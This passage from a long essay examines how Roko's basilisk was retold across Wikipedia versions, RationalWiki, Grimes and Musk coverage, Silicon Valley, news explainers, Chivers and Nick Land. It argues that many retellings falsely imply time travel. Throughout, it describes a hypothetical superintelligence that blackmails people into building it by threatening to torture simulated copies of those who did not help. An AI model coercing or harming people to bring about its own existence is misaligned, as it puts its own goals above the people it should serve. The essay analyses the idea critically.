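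The participants chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for LessWrong's users in general. The error could go either way, since people with strong feelings about the basilisk may have been more likely to answer, while those it upset most may have left the community. RationalWiki's editors accept that the result is not statistically valid but still see "non-negligible ongoing concern" in it. The word "ongoing" overstates the result, because the question asked whether people had ever felt anxious, and someone who was anxious for one night in 2010 would have answered yes.

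### Wikipedia's changing text

Writers kept using RationalWiki as a reference on the basilisk after Bensinger's correction. It hosted a copy of the deleted post, which the anthropologist Beth Singler cited in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, her 2018 article on the basilisk as a kind of implicit religion. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) recommended RationalWiki as "the definitive source on the subject".

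Wikipedia's article had worse errors than RationalWiki's until Wikipedia's editors improved it. The blog The Daily Omnivore copied the earlier text in November 2023 under the title *Roko's basilisk*, so readers can compare that version with Wikipedia's from late 2026.

| | November 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the AI does** | Traps people for ever in virtual realities | Punishes people, with simulations mentioned only in passing |
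| **Can it causally affect people in the present?** | No | No |
| **Why the earlier agent gives in** | The later agent knows what the earlier one will do | The earlier agent anticipates a threat |
| **Newcomb's closed box** | Contents vary with what the player does | Contents fixed before the player chooses |
| **What Roko wanted** | No mention that he opposed building the AI | To argue against building it, according to Bensinger |

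The statement that the AI can't causally affect people in the present was therefore already there in 2023, but much of the surrounding text suggested that it could. The AI would "trap anyone capable of creating it throughout time" and force them to work on creating it for eternity. A passage on the prisoner's dilemma described two AIs "attempting to establish themselves in the past". This is the closest of the wiki and magazine retellings to the time-travel version, and it appeared in an encyclopedia that many people would have trusted more than RationalWiki.

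Part of the misreading probably comes from the story of Alice and Bob on the LessWrong wiki page *Roko's basilisk*. In it, Alice, the earlier agent, foresees the threat by reading Bob's code, and Bob, the later agent, can "(seemingly)" blackmail her. Wikipedia's 2023 version dropped "seemingly" and gave the important knowledge to Bob instead of Alice. It said the later agent could force the earlier one to comply because it knew what the earlier one would do "through its existence farther ahead in time".

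That can't work, because however much Bob knows about Alice's decision once it is in the past, he can't influence it, just as a historian can't make Napoleon stay out of Russia. The threat works only if Alice predicts what Bob will do. A reader who thinks Bob's power comes from being in the future has to imagine him somehow reaching back in time. By late 2026 Wikipedia's editors had restored "seemingly" and explained that the later agent might influence the earlier one "through the anticipated threat".

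The mistake about Newcomb's problem was similar. If the contents of the closed box really varied with what the player did after the predictor had gone, the choice would change the past.

Other details had also changed in the retelling. The 2023 text dated Yudkowsky's Reddit explanation to 2015, but he wrote it in August 2014. The error may have arisen because Bensinger quoted the same passage in 2015. The 2023 text also had Auerbach saying that the singularity and the basilisk bring about the equivalent of God. In the 2026 version, he describes what the singularity means to Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users, and the sentence no longer mentions the basilisk.

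The number of people reportedly harmed rose and then fell across versions of Wikipedia's article. The 2021 version attributed to Yudkowsky a statement that the post gave some readers nervous breakdowns, but none of the three sources cited for this contained it. His deletion notice had mentioned "psychological damage" to some readers. The 2023 version described users reporting nightmares and mental breakdowns. The late 2026 version mentions one person with nightmares and adds that others later dismissed reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential.

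The mistake about Roko's purpose has lasted longer. Wikipedia now includes Bensinger's account of what Roko was arguing for, but its comparison with Pascal's wager still presents the basilisk as an argument that a rational person should help create the AI.

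## The third case: songs, jokes, videos and explainers since 2015

In 2015, the year LessWrong lifted its ban, the Canadian musician Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". The name puns on Roko and rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. The character wears wigs and huge dresses in that style and ends up stabbed on a tennis court. Pappas (2018), in *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date*, quotes Grimes as saying that the character is "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but also resembles Marie Antoinette.

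According to the gossip column Page Six, Elon Musk was planning to tweet the same pun three years later when he found that Grimes had already made it, and he contacted her. On 7 May 2018 he tweeted "Rococo basilisk", and the two appeared as a couple at the Met Gala. Roko's original post had already mentioned Musk as the kind of person the AI would favour, because he was "single-handedly changing the faces of high-impact industries". In November 2026 Musk commented on the basilisk with one word, "True", which could apply to any version of it.

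Grimes released "We Appreciate Power", with lyrics about an artificial superintelligence, in November 2018, according to a meme site's page on *Roko's basilisk*. But the romance probably did more than either song to spread the idea, because journalists writing about the celebrity couple had to explain a decision theory argument in a few paragraphs.

### Revenge on people who are still alive

In the simplest popular version, the AI takes power, finds out who failed to help and hurts them. It involves no copies or time travel. The HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* used this version in "Facial Recognition", an episode that Hidden Remote's *How HBO is prepping us for the A.I. revolution* (2018) dates to 22 April, two weeks before Musk's tweet. Gilfoyle, a gloomy programmer, decides to cooperate with an AI company after all. He reasons that if an all-powerful AI is inevitable, our new rulers "will punish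 those of us who did not help them get there". He then asks his boss to put this in an email, because he wants the machines to know one day that he "chipped in". TheWrap's *'Silicon Valley' Fact Check* quotes both lines.

The email makes the order of events clear, since Gilfoyle creates a record now for a machine to read later. But he doesn't say why the machine would care, and his overlords just seem to hold grudges. Roko's AI, by contrast, would punish people so that others, foreseeing this, would help it arrive sooner.

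TheWrap supplied a motive by saying that a malevolent AI would want to eliminate every risk to its existence, including its human creators. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's argument, in which the AI is benevolent and endangers the people who didn't help create it. TheWrap's version would also make Gilfoyle's plan unwise, because the written proof he asks for would identify him as one of the creators.

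In Vice's *What Is Roko's Basilisk*, the AI also kills people who didn't help. The piece starts from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which it treats as a program for pursuing human good. Things could always be a little better, so the AI never stops, and the best thing anyone can do now is help build it. Anyone who does something else is "impeding progress and should be eliminated".

That explains why the AI would have wanted help, but not why it would punish anyone once it exists, when nobody can impede its creation. Roko's answer was that people would foresee the punishment and act on it beforehand. A reader who hasn't been told this might think the AI reaches back in time to influence people, though nothing in the Vice article suggests that it does.

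Sophie Ward suggested a more ordinary motive in The Conversation on 17 May 2018, which was that torturing the people who resisted its creation would help the AI deter insurrection. Rulers have often punished old enemies to frighten new ones. An AI that followed causal decision theory (CDT) could do the same, and this motive doesn't require anyone in 2010 to have predicted anything.

Ward does mention a time machine, but in describing the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who might be "someone with a time machine, or a supercomputer". She then writes that a person who hears of the basilisk has to make a decision "in the same way". This puts the AI in the predictor's place, when in Roko's argument the living human does the predicting. A reader who follows the comparison could easily assume the AI has the time machine. Ward also makes the paradox depend on whether the player believes the predictor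 is infallible, though a far less reliable predictor would also produce it.

### Clones and simulations

Other writers kept the copies in their accounts. A columnist for Maclean's described the AI as blackmailing people who are alive today, then added in parentheses that the victims would apparently have to live in a computer simulation to suffer for ever. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* describes a benevolent AI "from the future" that threatens to clone people and torture the clones. "Clone" is an unfortunate word because it usually means a genetic twin, whose pain few people would think of as their own. The threat depends on the copy having the victim's mind.

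James Felton's 2025 article for IFLScience, *Roko's basilisk*, is one of the better popular accounts. He quotes Roko directly and uses the prisoner's dilemma to introduce timeless decision theory (TDT). He also quotes the philosopher Isabel Millar, who makes the timing of the torture clear by writing that the basilisk could "in future" recreate a simulation of someone and torture it forever.

Felton writes that the AI may "retroactively punish" people. The trade magazine Quality used the same phrase in its article on *Roko's basilisk*, as did a chatbot that Lincoln asked for a definition in *Roko's Basilisk and Technological Theology* (2022). That phrase is accurate, but Felton also writes of "retroactive blackmail", which has the same problem as tracingwoodgrains's wording.

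### "Even without a time machine"

Few news outlets, if any, say outright that the AI travels back in time. Ward and Pappas don't, and neither do Vice and TheWrap. Maclean's came closest in a 2018 column, which suggested that a "proto-AI" might already be spreading its threat through people's minds and that a future AI might be working through Musk and Grimes. The suggestion was plainly a joke, and the column ended with an apology to readers for having passed the threat on.

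The rAVe Pubs newsletter *Volume 13, Issue 2* (2019) describes "an evil AI from the future" that blackmails people into creating it and punishes "people today". Both phrases are ambiguous. "People today" could mean that the punishment happens today or only that the victims are alive today. An AI "from the future" could be one that will exist later, but in films the phrase usually means that something has travelled back to the present.

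Explainers come closer to the time-travel version than the news does. The entry on *Roko's basilisk* by Envisioning, a technology research institute, describes an AI powerful enough to "simulate or influence past events". An AI could simulate 2010 in perfect detail without changing anything that happened then, whereas influencing 2010 would require backward causation. The entry also describes punishment as a way of "retroactively incentivizing cooperation", although an incentive has to exist, at least as an expectation, before people act on it.

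CodeSOTA's explainer, *Roko's basilisk*, is stranger because it puts a correct explanation under misleading wording. Its summary says that the AI "reaches back through time" by simulating and torturing copies, but the copies would live and suffer in the AI's own time. A later section says that the AI can "influence the past without violating causality". The diagram there shows two agents whose decisions match because they reason identically, with no causal arrow between them. This is a fair picture of an acausal link, but it doesn't support the claim that the AI influences the past. The page's opening line describes an AI that punishes you for not helping create it "before it even exists", a phrase that could apply to either the helping or the punishing.

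Isaac Arthur, who makes online videos about futurism, said in a 2024 episode that the future can reach back "even without a time machine". Listeners who already understand the argument will take this as a vivid way of saying that expectations affect behaviour, but to anyone else it sounds like time travel by some cleverer means.

These writers need a short phrase for an idea that takes several paragraphs to explain, and readers may not wait for the explanation. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, a reissued article on a science-writing blog, jokes that people who look into the basilisk tend to stop when they reach the words "timeless decision theory". Writers who say "reaches back through time" avoid having to explain the theory, but they make a different claim.

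### Tom Chivers and blackmail "from the future"

The journalist Tom Chivers, a more careful writer, used similar language in his 2019 book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. In his account, the basilisk offers not to make a perfect copy of its victims' minds and torture it for billions of subjective years if they work to bring it about as fast as possible. Chivers explains that such a copy would essentially be the person, so making it would amount to bringing them back to life. He concludes that, in essence, something that doesn't exist yet "may be blackmailing you from the future".

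Most of Chivers's description is right. The AI doesn't exist yet, any torture would happen in the future, and the AI wants to exist sooner. But "blackmailing" is misleading, because in ordinary blackmail somebody delivers a threat, and the present tense suggests that the AI is doing this now. In Roko's argument, the victims have to work out the threat themselves from what they think the AI will do. LessWrong's page on *Roko's basilisk* explains this more precisely with an example in which Alice learns of the threat by reading Bob's code before it runs.

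In *Book Review*, Aaronson (2019) praises Chivers for wanting to understand complicated arguments and "be able to repeat them back correctly" before attacking them. Chivers also wrote "in essence", which shows that he meant the phrase as a summary. The phrase does less harm in a book, where readers can get the rest of the argument, than in a quotation.

Carl Brown, who publishes as Internet of Bugs, quoted Chivers's passage in an attack on arguments about superintelligent AI. The West Coast Stat Views blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces it. Brown introduces the passage by saying that predicting humanity's behaviour is "only the beginning of the powers of a Super-AI". This introduction makes blackmailing people from the future look like one more power, but the AI in the passage only needs to be able to copy minds and hurt them.

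Brown does keep the sentence about copies. He worries that the public will imagine an AI that can bring people back to life to torture them, so he seems to have read the passage as being about resurrection rather than time travel. But his quotation omits any reason to expect the AI to carry out its threat. Most of Roko's critics rejected the argument on that point, and without it, readers can't tell that the critics included Yudkowsky, on whose website Brown says the belief began. Brown does acknowledge that some people worried about AI say they don't believe any version of the argument.

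The blogger at West Coast Stat Views adds that the AI would be going to a lot of trouble over something that "couldn't possibly influence past events". This is correct and a useful reply to anyone who believes the time-travel version, but it doesn't refute Roko, whose argument already assumes that the AI can't affect the past and tries to find it a motive to punish people anyway. Yudkowsky had made the same objection in 2014 and conceded that it wasn't enough by itself.

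### Nick Land's invasion from the future

Some writers do claim literally that the future acts on the present. The British philosopher Nick Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later became a leading theorist of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that grew up online. In his essay "Machinic Desire" he called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona attributes to him a belief in "retro-causality" and quotes another essay in which stories work on us "as if a tendril of tomorrow were burrowing back". The scholarly article *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso* identifies two main features of Land's theory of time: the future is as real as the past, and it can interfere with the present.

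Land calls an idea that makes itself real "hyperstition", and in 1995 he described its fictional qualities as working like "a time-travelling device". *Roko's Wager* (2022), a piece of fiction in Sci Phi Journal, shows how this could happen with the basilisk. Enough engineers hear about the thought experiment, take it seriously and use their talents to build the AI. They act because of a story they have already heard, so the finished machine doesn't have to send anything back in time.

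Shuja Haider connected Land with Roko in Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017). Haider begins with *Back to the Future Part II* and writes that Roko "accidentally opened up a new timeline". He describes the AI as "requisitioning human history" to hasten its own birth, and says that for Land in the 1990s "the Basilisk was already here". Haider uses a lot of time-travel imagery, but in his explanation of the threat, the AI resurrects people by simulation and punishes them afterwards. He also suggests that Roko gave the AI the idea, because it will find his post in the archives it learns from, which would be the past influencing the future in the usual way.

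Zoda (2021) devotes a thesis chapter to the basilisk as hyperstition, and quotes the critic Elizabeth Sandifer's remark that visions of an AI heaven and an AI hell "reach backwards to the present". But Zoda explains this as people acting on a forecast. People who know what the AI would reward and punish see their present choices differently, because those choices affect how they would fare in the future they imagine.

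Neither Haider nor Zoda shows that Land influenced Roko's post. The evidence suggests instead that Land borrowed from Roko. Land's horror story *Phyl-Undhu* (2014) has a character who "wants not to have thought certain things", much as Roko wished he had never learned about these ideas, and Sandifer considers the story blatantly modelled on Roko's break with LessWrong. Neoreactionaries and LessWrong users shared some readers, so Land's language may have influenced later retellings, particularly academic ones. The phrase "reaching back" on RationalWiki's page about *Roko's basilisk* seems a more likely model for a web explainer like CodeSOTA's, though there's no proof of copying there either.

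### Recent definitions, and the religious reading

By 2026 readers could find quite good short definitions. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on *Roko's basilisk* describes an "otherwise benevolent" superintelligence that would punish people who knew it might exist and didn't contribute, in order to encourage them to contribute. This definition includes the AI's motive, which Vice and TheWrap had both changed.

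Albert Burneko's definition in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) also gets the order of events right. In it, an "omnipotent" AI arises and then decides to punish those who anticipated it and either opposed it or refused to help. Burneko adds that these people might also be endangering their descendants. Roko's argument doesn't include a threat to descendants, but such a threat would let the AI target people who expect to die before it arrives, without resurrecting anyone.

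He goes on to say that the basilisk "makes the future into the past". Burneko means this as a political complaint, though out of context it could pass for the time-travel version. He was writing after staff at the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and he thinks people in the industry want the public to accept its arrival as inevitable. In his view the basilisk encourages the same attitude by having people react to an imagined future as though it were settled and they could no longer refuse to build the AI. The complaint is reasonable when applied to Gilfoyle, who assumes that the AI is inevitable, but it applies less well to Roko, who wanted people to build a different kind of AI.

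The anthropologist Beth Singler has a different account of the story's appeal. She announced her research in *Don't Read This Post* (Singler, 2016) and published it as *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. She treats expectations of a superintelligence with a will of its own as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in something its followers regard as secular. She was interested in LessWrong users' fear of a machine that judges people because they wanted to perfect human reason and looked down on religion. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* quotes her and also compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager.

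This reading fits the retellings better than it fits the original post. Popular writers made the AI all-powerful and vengeful, and the torture eternal, whereas Roko's AI punished people to change their behaviour. The religious pattern doesn't encourage the time-travel version, since a last judgement comes after the deeds it judges. The resemblance to religion doesn't prove that it drew people in, either. The basilisk also makes a convenient joke, because the writer can tell readers that they are now doomed for having read about it. Pappas and the Maclean's columnist both apologise for this, and Metavert ends its explainer by assuring future superintelligences of its loyalty and asking them to "update our file accordingly".

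Some people outside LessWrong apparently took the idea more seriously. Zoda reports that Singler found a Twitter user who said that whether they wanted grandchildren would depend on whether Roko's basilisk was true.
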